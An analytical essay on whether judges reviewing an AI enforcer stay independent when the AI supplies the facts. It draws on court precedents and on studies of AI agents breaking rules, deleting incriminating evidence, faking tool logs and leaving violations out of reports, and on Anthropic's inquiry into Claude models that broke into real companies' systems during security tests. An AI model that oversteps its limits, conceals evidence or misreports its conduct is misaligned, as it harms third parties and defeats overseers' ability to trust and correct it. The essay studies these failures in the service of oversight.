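The strict standard helps only if a better inquiry is possible. With no camera on the jetty, perhaps no honest inquiry could make anyone 90% sure that the settlement was holding people captive. The standard would then lead the judges to reverse lawful actions too, which would harm the captives.

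### When other people know what happened

An enforcer is also rarely the only source of facts, because the people involved can describe what happened to them. The woman at the gate can say why she turned back, and the families who left by boat can say that nobody stopped them.

Users of AI systems already provide this kind of evidence. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X, many of them as screenshots. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to have deceived a user, ignored instructions or done something similar. They did not need the developers' cooperation or access to their logs. But screenshots can be faked, and the method can find only what a user noticed and chose to post. It would not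 catch, for example, an agent quietly deleting a file that nobody missed.

The settlement's residents would have the same blind spots, and the enforcer has cut their links to the outside. Even if the woman reached the judges, they might reasonably give her word limited weight, since a captive could be too frightened to complain. If a free resident would tell the judges she was free to leave 90% of the time, and a captive would say so 60% of the time, then her saying so would count against the enforcer by only 3 to 2. Judges who were 80.5% confident that the enforcer had acted lawfully would drop to about 73% and still uphold the action.

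Her testimony would be worth much more if it led the judges to something they could check. She might mention the flood or the boats, and the judges could ask the neighbouring settlement whether two families had arrived that morning. An advocate looking for such leads on her behalf would probably find more than she would alone. So the critic's claim about sources is true only while nobody who was there can reach the judges and the judges cannot follow up what they hear.

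### Whether one fault spoils both the action and the evidence

Some faults would affect an enforcer's action but not its evidence. If an enforcer confused two addresses and cut off the wrong settlement, its logs would probably show this clearly, and judges with only those logs could still reverse the action. The critic's third premise is more plausible when the enforcer is mistaken about what is happening, because it will repeat the mistake in its report, or when it has a goal that gives it a reason both to break a rule and to hide the breach.

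Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested a goal of this kind. He told AI models to monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages revealed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and was lying injured in the basement. The chief executive then asked the AI to delete everything the employee had written that day. The 16 models had ten attempts each and deleted incriminating messages in 105 of the 160. Four models never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help every time.

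The test closely resembles an enforcer's job, since the same system watches people, acts and keeps the evidence. But it used a single invented scenario and models that are now nearly a year old or older, and the chief executive had asked for the deletion. It shows that one instruction can corrupt both conduct and evidence in many models, but not how often they would conceal something without being told to.

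*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule in a company document, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment. Telling the agents to keep going until the work was done, and prompting them again when they stopped, raised violations from 32% to 44%. Nearly all of the violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. The agents' final reports often left the violations out, though nobody had told the agents to hide anything. The researchers detected the violations with code that checked the tools' logs and ignored what the agents wrote.

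In *The Agent Knew* (2026), four open models sometimes took unauthorized actions after reading the fact that should have stopped them. Depending on the model, 5% to 71% of the reports that followed were false. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the false reports, because in a group of cases where 80% were false, showing the agent the true activity log just before it wrote the report lowered the figure only to 71%.

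The studies differ on whether the worst offenders also conceal the most. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, the versions that cheated more tended to disclose less, with a correlation of −0.74. In *The Agent Knew*, the model that broke the rules most often, in 13% of its runs, gave false reports after only 5% of those violations, while the two that broke them least often lied about roughly half or more of theirs. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model that rarely breaks the rules may still lie when it does, which could make its violations the hardest to catch.

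### If the enforcer is reliable

A defender of the arrangement might say that none of this matters if the AI is good enough. If an enforcer is right 99% of the time, judges who always agree with it will also be right 99% of the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is like a boss and a subordinate who nearly always prefer the same project, so she loses little by approving whatever he proposes.

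That is a good reason to want a reliable enforcer, but accepting it means giving up on the separation. Judges who always agree with the enforcer add nothing to the 99% and can't help with the remaining 1%, which are the cases a community would want them for.

They would also need some way to know that the figure was 99%, and asking the enforcer would not be a good way to find out. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what language models said they would do in various situations with what they did. The answers to direct questions predicted almost nothing about a particular model's behaviour, and the models understated how often they would do harm. Their answers were more accurate when the question was about AI assistants in general, perhaps because they no longer had to admit to bad behaviour of their own.

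A public record of past accuracy that outsiders have checked is a better basis for trust. But *Persuasion for the long run* finds that when the record contains only coarse summary statistics, a sender with a reputation to protect can still achieve everything Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can. So an enforcer could have an excellent published score and still get judges to uphold many unlawful actions.

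A good record may also belong to a version of the system that is no longer in use. Developers release new versions every few months, and Ozer and colleagues found that rule-breaking depended far more on the version than on the task or the pressure the agent was under. Later versions cheated less, some of them far less, but one family cheated at high rates in every version. The researchers recommend that agencies using AI tools test each new version. Judges who had learned to trust one version of an enforcer would have to start again with the next.

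### Looking for contradictions

The last objection, which any trial lawyer would make, is that false stories are hard to keep consistent. If the enforcer made something up, a timestamp or a message somewhere in two million records may contradict it.

This sometimes works. *The Agent Knew* found that some agents asked for permission after they had already done something unauthorized. When they did, 70% of their final reports were false, compared with 8% when they didn't. A judge who noticed a late request would have good reason to distrust the rest of the account. But one model gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it had made such a request. The judge would also need the activity log to see when the request came, and a 40-page summary might not include it.

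Agents can also tamper with the log. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation by Wijk and colleagues involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 7% of transcripts contained fake records of the agent's tool use. If an agent can write its own log, it can make the log match its account of what it did.

A bigger difficulty is that a record can mislead without containing anything false. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* examined what agents told users after 467 episodes of cheating on coding tasks. Only 22% of the reports said or implied that the code followed the instructions when it didn't, and 55% disclosed the problem at least partly. Other agents recognized the problem in their reasoning but didn't mention it to the user. Checking for contradictions won't catch such an omission, because there is no statement for other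 evidence to contradict. The settlement's judges could check every sentence about the gate against the film without discovering that there was a jetty. Judges can sometimes learn from an omission, but only if they have some idea of what they should have been shown.

### Separation as a matter of degree

The critic's argument is valid, and an enforcer that was the only monitor of a closed settlement might satisfy all four premises. Most arrangements would satisfy them only in part, so it is more useful to ask how separate the judges are than whether they are separate. One measure is how much more often they would reverse an unlawful action than a lawful one. In the opening calculation they reversed neither kind, so the separation was only nominal. In the prosecutor example they reversed 40 of the 70 unlawful actions and none of the lawful ones, because the enforcer had to report its results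 honestly and the judges were willing to rule against it.

A source of evidence outside the enforcer's control can limit it more. Suppose an inspector visits after every inquiry and reports correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the enforcer's. If the enforcer knows she is coming and redesigns its inquiry to allow for her, it can get the judges to uphold at most 38.5% of its actions, down from 60%. The table compares this with the other arrangements, for 100 actions of which 30 are lawful. The judges uphold an action if they think it is at least 50% likely to be lawful, unless the table gives another threshold.

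| What the judges have | Lawful actions upheld (of 30) | Unlawful actions reversed (of 70) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| An inquiry designed by the enforcer | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| The same, but they uphold only at 90% | 30 | 67 | 97 |
| An inquiry designed by the enforcer, then an inspector | 29 | 61 | 90 |
| A perfect inquiry | 30 | 70 | 100 |

How separate the judges are therefore depends partly on how much of the disputed story they can learn from someone other than the enforcer, and on whether that person would make the same mistakes. It also depends on whether the judges know which inquiries the enforcer ran, and on what they do when the evidence is inconclusive. The strict threshold does very well in the table, but only because in the example the enforcer can produce evidence as good as the judges demand.

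The judges' inspector would also be short of time. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, because a boss with too many decisions, or too little time for each, can't inform herself about any of them. If the inspector could visit only one case in ten, chosen at random, the enforcer could still get the judges to uphold 57% of its actions, and the judges would be right about 72% of the time instead of 70%.

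## Formal and practical independence in court decisions

Courts have long reviewed bodies that gather their own facts and decide far more cases than judges could rehear. American judges faced this problem in the early twentieth century, when new government agencies began to settle thousands of claims a year. The European Court of Human Rights faced a more serious version of it in the 1990s, when it examined official inquiries into killings in which soldiers or police were possible suspects. The American cases mainly concern whether judges have the power to find facts for themselves, while the European cases mainly concern whether investigators who had that power used it.

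### A barge near Mobile

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Crowell v. Benson* (1932) began when Joe Knudsen, a shipyard worker near Mobile, Alabama, was injured while splicing cable on Charles Benson's barge. A 1927 federal statute required employers to compensate maritime workers for injuries on navigable waters, even if the employer was not at fault. Benson said that Knudsen had never been his employee.

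Such claims went to a deputy commissioner, in this case Letus Crowell. He could investigate, summon witnesses, hold a hearing and decide the claim, and he did not have to follow the rules of evidence that bind a court. Crowell found that Knudsen was an employee and ordered Benson to pay. Benson then went to a federal court, which could set aside any order that was "not in accordance with law". The judge refused to consider Crowell's record. He heard the earlier witnesses again, and some new ones, and found that Knudsen had not been an employee. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the judge was entitled to hear the evidence afresh.

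Benson's lawyers complained that Crowell had relied partly on private inquiries and had not revealed the inquiries or their results. A court that could look only at Crowell's record could not review them. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, replied that the statute required every fact and its source to appear in the record, where the parties could challenge it. Anything Crowell knew but had not put in evidence could not support an order.

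Hughes was willing to leave most facts to the commissioner, including how the accident happened, how bad the injury was and even whether the worker's drunkenness had caused it. Leaving these facts to the commissioner was quick, cheap and expert, and courts already relied on juries and on court officers who calculated damages. According to the National Constitution Center's summary of *Crowell v. Benson*, neither the majority nor the dissenters thought that a judge or jury had to find every fact in such cases.

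But Hughes made an exception for two facts: whether the injury happened on navigable waters and whether Knudsen was Benson's employee. In his view, Congress had the constitutional power to impose this kind of liability only if both were true. If a commissioner could settle them conclusively, he could extend his authority to anyone by finding that they were an employer. Where fundamental rights depend on the facts, Hughes wrote, "finality as to facts becomes in effect finality in law". A judge may be free to hold that the law covers only employees, but this freedom has little practical effect if she must accept someone else's finding about who is an employee. Hughes concluded that the court should decide these two facts "upon its own record and the facts elicited before it".

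Hughes had made the same point more bluntly a year earlier, in a speech that Goldstein (2026) quotes in *The Lost World of Jurisdictional and Constitutional Facts*. He imagined an unscrupulous administrator who would happily leave the general principles to others, as long as he could "find the facts for the people of my country".

Goldstein reads *Crowell* as setting three levels of review. For ordinary facts, a court accepts the agency's finding if substantial evidence supports it, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. For constitutional facts, on which a person's constitutional rights depend, the court weighs the evidence itself but can use the agency's record. Jurisdictional facts determine whether an agency has authority over a case. When the Constitution makes that authority depend on such facts, as in *Crowell*, the court must hold a new hearing and gather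 its own evidence.

### Brandeis's dissent

Justice Louis Brandeis thought Hughes had confused collecting evidence with judging it. A court can reach an independent conclusion from evidence somebody else has collected. Federal judges had often done so in equity cases, where hearing testimony in open court became common only in 1913. So even if the Constitution required a judge to decide whether Knudsen was an employee, Brandeis thought the judge could do so from the 78 printed pages of evidence Crowell had already taken.

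The statute also provided for a public hearing with lawyers, compulsory witnesses and a stenographer. Brandeis asked what purpose these served if the hearing was only a rehearsal for a trial. Benson could have presented all his evidence to Crowell. If employers could start again in court, they could hold evidence back, see how the first hearing went and then make an injured worker prove the case a second time. The delay would favour the side that could better afford it, usually the employer.

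Brandeis also saw no reason to treat employment differently from the other facts on which Benson's liability depended. Knudsen's claim would have failed too if he had been a member of the ship's crew, if drunkenness alone had caused the accident, or if he had not been hurt. Congress had given the commissioner power to decide "all questions" about a claim. Brandeis feared that the majority's reasoning, applied consistently, would seriously impair every agency of this kind.

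Brandeis's argument seems to have persuaded two colleagues. Goldstein reports that only Brandeis dissented when the justices first discussed the case, and that Harlan Stone and Owen Roberts joined him after Hughes circulated his draft. Stone wrote to Brandeis that even if the commissioner's power had to be limited, that was no reason to destroy "his power as a collector of evidence".

The dissent is persuasive about a commissioner like Crowell, who heard evidence from both men and had no obvious stake in which one won, but much less so about an official who collects the evidence on his own conduct. Brandeis also accepted that some cases needed more protection. In *Ng Fung Ho v. White* (1922), he wrote for the Court that people who claimed to be American citizens were entitled to have a court decide that claim before the government deported them, because deportation could take away "all that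 makes life worth living". Cutting off a settlement is more like deporting someone than ordering an employer to pay compensation.

But a new hearing does not guarantee a more accurate answer. Work in the shipyard was so loosely organized that, in Goldstein's view, Knudsen could plausibly have been an employee, an independent contractor or a volunteer. Benson got a second opinion from someone who did not depend on Crowell, but it is hard to say who was right.

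### A dead horse and a shrinking doctrine

Hughes was building on an idea that Goldstein traces to seventeenth-century England, where the royal courts reviewed local officials mainly to see whether they had stayed within their authority. In 1668 a winemaker objected to a tax that officials could levy only on "strong wines". He said that his were "low wines", and the court let him prove it to a jury. In a Massachusetts case of 1891, health officials had killed a man's horse under a law about animals with glanders, a contagious disease. The trial judge found that the horse had been healthy, and the state's highest court held that the officials' own finding did not protect them, because the law gave them power only over horses that actually had the disease.

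As Brandeis had predicted, it was hard to say which facts were jurisdictional, because almost any fact that makes someone liable can be described as a condition of the agency's authority. Felix Frankfurter, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, thought the distinction sterile, and the Court soon became reluctant to extend it. The Court also relaxed the constitutional limits on what Congress could regulate, so fewer cases depended on facts like those in *Crowell*. Goldstein shows the doctrine's decline by counting pages in a leading casebook on administrative law. The first edition, in 1940, had 51 pages on jurisdictional and constitutional facts, and the editions since 2011 have had none.

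American courts now generally decide questions of law for themselves but accept an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes but left deference on facts in place. Goldstein describes deference on facts as part of an exchange in which courts gave up close review and agencies accepted stricter procedures for their formal hearings, including limited rights to obtain the other side's evidence and a ban on private communications with the person deciding the case. An AI enforcer would need to operate under something similar to receive the same deference.

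Parts of the older approach survive where more is at stake. The Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2025 that a person who claims to be a citizen can have a court decide the claim afresh before deportation. Several anti-discrimination statutes provide for a new hearing in court, and some lower courts accept evidence from outside the agency's record when someone brings a constitutional challenge.

### The prosecutor who believed the report

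On the night of 29 September 1993, Turkish security forces set up an ambush near Kesentaş, a village in south-east Turkey. They were looking for members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. During the shooting that followed, a bullet killed a villager named Havva Ergi in the doorway of her family's house. Her brother said the security forces had fired on the village, while the government blamed the PKK.

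In the European Court of Human Rights case *Ergi v. Turkey* (1998), the public prosecutor responsible for investigating a woman's death, Mustafa Yüce, was not a gendarme (a member of the military police force that patrols the countryside). But he based his decision on an incident report by a local gendarmerie commander, İsa Gündoğdu, who had concluded that the PKK must have shot her by accident. Yüce named PKK members as the suspects and passed the file to another court's prosecutor.

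Yüce had several reasons to check Gündoğdu's conclusion. Gündoğdu had arrived after the shooting stopped, and his information seems to have come from brief coded radio messages. He said he didn't know which officers or units had taken part. His own sketch map also cast doubt on his conclusion, because it showed security forces to the south and the PKK to the east, and the bullet had probably come from the south or south-east. Yüce did not interview the family, other villagers or any of the soldiers, and the file had no plan of the house to show where the shot could have come from.

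Yüce later said that he had no reason to think the report was wrong and would have expected a complaint if the security forces had been responsible. The court was "struck by the heavy reliance" he had placed on the gendarmes' conclusion. It held that the authorities' duty to investigate began as soon as they knew of the death, whether or not the family complained, and that they had failed to investigate effectively.

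Even so, the court could not establish who had fired the bullet. It relied largely on the European Commission of Human Rights, which did most of the court's fact-finding at the time. The commission had summoned ten witnesses but could not compel them to attend. Only four came, and none of them had seen the shooting. The government did not identify the officers who took part, and the first copy of the map it supplied was blurred and missing its bottom section. A clearer copy confirmed only months after the hearing that Gündoğdu had marked security forces to the south. Judges can recognize that an investigator relied too heavily on one side but may still be unable to recover the evidence he should have gathered.

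The court turned its criticism of Yüce into a general rule in *Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a case about a police officer who shot a man dead in Belfast. The rule requires investigators to have no hierarchical or institutional connection with the people implicated in a death, and also to be independent in practice. The court cited the prosecutor in *Ergi* as its example of someone who lacked practical independence.

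### A thorough inquiry by the army

According to *Strasbourg's U-Turn on Independence as Part of an Effective Investigation* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights wavered for years over whether investigators had to be as independent as trial judges. The court addressed the question directly in *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v. Turkey* (2015).

Cihan Tunç was a 20-year-old conscript in the gendarmerie who helped guard an oil company's site. Early one morning in February 2004, he died of a gunshot wound at a guard post where another soldier was on duty. That soldier, called M.S. in the judgment, said Tunç had been playing with his rifle and that it went off after M.S. had stepped outside. Because the death occurred in the armed forces, a military prosecutor took charge of the investigation, and gendarmes collected much of the evidence.

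Formal independence looks weaker here than in *Ergi*, but the investigators did far more. Within hours, the military prosecutor was at the hospital, where he ordered an autopsy and questioned M.S., while a civilian prosecutor supervised the search of the guard post. Experts tested both men's hands for gunshot residue, and a police laboratory matched the spent cartridge to Tunç's rifle. When the prosecutor closed the case, the family's lawyer could examine and copy the whole file. The family appealed, arguing that nobody had clearly established the bullet's path. A military court agreed and also wanted an explanation for the residue on M.S.'s hands.

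The prosecutor went back with three experts and a man of similar build to Tunç. They stretched a string from the bullet mark on the ceiling to the barrel of a rifle and tried to reconstruct how Tunç had been holding it. They concluded that he had accidentally pulled the trigger while leaning on the rifle to stand up.

In 2013 a chamber of seven judges held by four votes to three that Turkey had still violated its duty to investigate. The majority objected that the military court that heard the appeal was not fully independent, because one of its members was a serving officer. Two years later the Grand Chamber, with seventeen judges, disagreed and found no violation. It treated independence as one of several things that make an investigation effective, along with thoroughness, speed and the family's involvement. If the investigators' formal position was open to doubt, the court would look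 more closely at whether this had made them less able to find out how the person died.

The dissenting judges sided with the chamber. One argument for their position is that outsiders usually judge an inquiry's thoroughness by reading its file, and the investigators decide what goes into the file. A biased investigator could produce an impressive file by working hard on every question except the awkward one. Formal independence is also easier to check before anyone knows how the inquiry will turn out. But under the dissenters' approach, a careful inquiry would fail because of who one of the judges worked for, even though his court had ruled in the family's favour and ordered the prosecutor to investigate further. The Grand Chamber's approach seems better as long as somebody outside the investigation can find the gaps, as the Tunç family did.

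### Two tests for the settlement's judges

These cases suggest two tests of whether judges are independent in practice. Judges should have the power to find facts afresh, and they should not rely on the account of those whose conduct is in question. An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. Yüce had the power to interview anyone in Kesentaş but never used it. A diligent judge whom the law confined to Crowell's record would have been willing to investigate but had no power to do so.

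In the settlement's case, the enforcer had authority to cut the outside links only if the settlement was stopping people from leaving. This is a jurisdictional fact in the old sense, like the glanders, and the three levels of review in *Crowell* would treat it very differently:

- **Substantial evidence.** The judges would probably have to uphold the action. The summary reports that a woman turned back at the gate and describes her as "prevented from leaving", which a reasonable person might accept.
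- **Independent judgment on the same record.** The judges could decide that one woman turning back proves very little. But they still wouldn't know about the flooded road or the two families who left by boat, because neither is in the summary.
- **A new hearing.** The judges could hear from the woman and the families, and might learn about both.

Brandeis's distinction between collecting and judging evidence therefore does not work for the settlement at the second level. It worked for Benson because he could add his own witnesses' testimony to Crowell's record, whereas the settlement had no part in making the enforcer's record.

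If the judges have the power to hold a new hearing, the second test is whether they use it. They would repeat Yüce's mistake if they accepted the summary without trying to reach the woman or asking which exits had cameras. The lack of complaints from residents would not excuse them, especially since the enforcer has cut the links residents would use to complain. Under the approach in *Tunç*, the judges could still use some of the enforcer's recordings, such as its film of the gate, if they had tested them against something else, as the experts did with the ceiling and the string.

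### Where the comparison breaks down

The courts' experience applies to an AI enforcer in one important respect, which is that the enforcer's authority would depend on facts it reports itself. Reviewers would be tempted to accept its report because it was already written and checking it would take time. The court cases also support part of the critic's four-premise argument that the separation is only nominal, since they show that judges with complete control of the law can still lose control of the outcome.

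The formal half of the European rule would be less useful. It tests for ties such as a shared chain of command, because an investigator may hesitate to accuse a superior or a colleague. An AI enforcer would not be the judges' superior or colleague, so the judges could pass the test and still depend on the enforcer for every fact.

Human institutions also tend to produce more than one account. Gündoğdu testified that the firing in Kesentaş had lasted about five minutes, but a letter from another prosecutor's office said that the fighting had continued into the night. He also had to explain away his own map. The commission could notice these conflicts because different people had written the documents at different times. If one AI system produced the map, the report and the letter, it could make them agree.

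The argument from expertise, however, is stronger for an AI than it was for Crowell. A judge in Alabama could probably tell an employee from a contractor about as well as a deputy commissioner could. But three judges who ignored the enforcer's two million records and relied on a few witnesses might well replace a correct finding with a wrong one. The settlement's judges would therefore do better to keep the enforcer's evidence and add their own than to copy the judge in *Crowell*, who refused to look at the commissioner's record.

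They would also have to do this often. In the year to June 1931, deputy commissioners disposed of 30,489 cases and only 101 new ones reached the federal courts, or about one in 300. It was practical for Hughes to offer new hearings because few people asked for them and because he limited them to two facts. Such a limit might not be possible for an enforcer with a short list of rules, because most disputes about what it did would be about whether anyone had broken a rule. On Hughes's reasoning, judges should find that kind of fact for themselves.

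## An AI's own account of its conduct as evidence

Judges who want to find the facts for themselves could start by questioning the enforcer. It might give them more than a human official could, because besides its summary and its answers, it may have left a chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before it acts or answers. If the enforcer wrote "the gate is locked, so they are holding her" just before it cut the settlement's links, the judges would have a record made before anyone had complained.

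In 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much weight to give this kind of evidence when it investigated why several of its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests. It had complete transcripts, including the models' reasoning, but still changed its explanation within about six weeks.

### The July explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured.

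Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. There were about 141,000 transcripts to cover, so the company used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. It found three incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
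- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that Claude had "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up rather than the models' conduct. It also cited the newest model's stopping by itself as grounds for some optimism.

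Most of the evidence for what Claude believed came from its own writing. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet it was using a simulation. But it had also written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the systems it met gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. A similar entry in a person's diary would be damaging because it would show that the writer had seen the objection. In July, Anthropic reported the entry but still treated the episode mainly as a mistake about the facts.

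### The transcripts that the search missed

The July search missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization that was going to review the incidents. One of the tests contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* commented that almost no other developer could have run an exercise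 on this scale, but that an incident from January had still gone unnoticed until August.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported preliminary signs of motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open how much the models had known. In a full reassessment published in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

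The reassessment focused on the three July incidents, for which the company had had the transcripts all along. It reached a different conclusion because the researchers had begun to test the models' explanations, using four main methods.

### Showing the evidence without its context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet, the researchers took the outputs its tools had returned during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

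The research model showed a smaller gap. When it was debating whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of the evidence as pointing that way, while separate copies counted 66%.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas the original was busy with a task. Unlike the copies, the original had also read a prompt saying that there was no internet access, so it may reasonably have taken the first signs of real access for part of a simulation. But this excuse weakens as evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

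In much of the inquiry, AI graders classified the models' statements, and the researchers could not check all of the classifications by hand. They therefore have more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question and recorded the model's answer. They could repeat this many times from the same point without one interview affecting the next, which is impossible with a human witness.

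Mythos 5's answers depended heavily on when it was asked. Shortly after the model settled on its plan to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published, almost none did. Someone who interviewed it only afterwards would have missed its most candid answers.

The answers also depended on who might read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the researchers described the exchange as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to 2% or less, and called the first figure a lazy hedge.

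Opus 4.7 reacted to pressure in the opposite way. In 75% of its initial answers, it said that it was authorized to attack the company. When the researchers asked who had authorized the attack, and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

Such a concession is hard to assess as evidence, because Opus 4.7 may have reconsidered or may have gone along with a leading question. The research model admitted at least some bias in every answer, but the question had already described the bias. Anthropic found that changes in wording altered the models' responses, and considered this the method's most serious limitation.

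### Rerunning the model with altered evidence

An experiment can also test a stated reason. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. The researchers went back to points in the transcript, edited what the model had seen and let it continue from there.

Evidence of a real internet made the model more likely to say, just before it committed to its plan, that the internet might be real. The share of runs in which it said this rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs whatever evidence it saw, so its statements about the internet did not predict its actions. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way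 to publish in 22% of runs.

Opus 4.7's account of its own conduct proved more reliable. In that account, the company was real but part of the exercise. If that was its reason for acting, more proof that the company was real should have made little difference, while a sign that the model lacked permission should have mattered a lot. This is roughly what happened. The model acted against the company's system in 69% of unaltered runs and 67% of runs with extra proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of those runs involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

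The reruns also made the good result from July less reassuring. When restarted from the point where it recognized a real company, the research model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If it had another 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if a run that has continued once tends to keep going, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Judges who saw in a log that an enforcer had stopped itself would likewise know only what it did on that occasion.

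Reruns have weaknesses too. Another model simulated some of the responses from the outside world, and each rerun began in the middle of a transcript, so the model may have been continuing bad behaviour already in the transcript. The researchers saw this effect in Mythos 5. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the behaviour in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

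### Reading the model's internal activity

The remaining method relies on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than on the model's output. One of the researchers' tools turns activations into short English descriptions. Another measures how closely the activations resemble the pattern that usually comes before a particular word.

The researchers looked at 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, or 19%, the first tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The second tool detected slightly more signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" than in comparable passages, although the model's text expressed no such doubt.

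These readings are suggestive, but the first tool can produce false output, and the second gives only scores for single words. The readings can also be ambiguous. When the model was arguing that its actions were harmless, some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", which may reveal a hidden motive or may just describe an argument anyone could read in the text.

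Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is reasonable while the tools are still new, but the methods researchers know best depend on the model's honesty and self-knowledge, and the methods that don't are harder to interpret.

### What the models did not hide

Anthropic found that Claude never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions. It also found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Both findings come from the company that made the models, and it had examined the fourth incident only briefly. The transcripts still give the findings some support, because they contained the models' commands and the responses to them, so the researchers could compare what Claude said with what it did. Judges could not make the same comparison if an AI enforcer decided what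 to store and what to show them.

An account can also mislead people without any concealment. Claude's stated reasoning misled an automated monitor as well.

The chain of thought may become less useful as evidence if developers train models on it, because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training for this reason, but in the spring of 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done it in a fraction of its training runs. Similarly, if developers rewarded an enforcer for reasoning that judges found convincing, its chain of thought could gradually become a defence of its conduct rather than a record of its actual reasoning.

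### Summaries of asylum interviews

The settlement's judges have a further difficulty, because most of their 40-page summary is about what other people did. The closest existing comparison is the UK Home Office, which uses a language model to summarize interviews with asylum seekers. A transcript can be 50 pages or longer. An official reads the summary as an aid in deciding whether the person may stay.

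The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the tool. Specialists checked every summary before an official used it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or leaving something out. With the remaining summaries, officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. In a sample, their decisions were about as good as those of officials who worked without the tool.

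That last result offers limited reassurance because the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the pilots couldn't show whether an official would have noticed a bad one. The designers had also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage behind it. Finding an omission would be even harder because she would have to read the whole transcript, losing the time the tool is meant to save.

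The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this is about six officials. None of the 11 officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decisions. But people don't always know what has influenced them, so asking them has much the same weakness as asking Claude why it attacked a company. A stronger test, like the reruns, would give some officials a summary with a known omission and others a complete one, then compare their decisions on the same case.

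In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked for the tools' error rates. In reply, the minister repeated the 9% and 23% figures from the pilots and said that the summary tool was not yet in operational use (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that it went into full use that month. They say that officials do not have to check summaries against the transcript, and that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a campaign organization, and the briefing calls for the tool's suspension.

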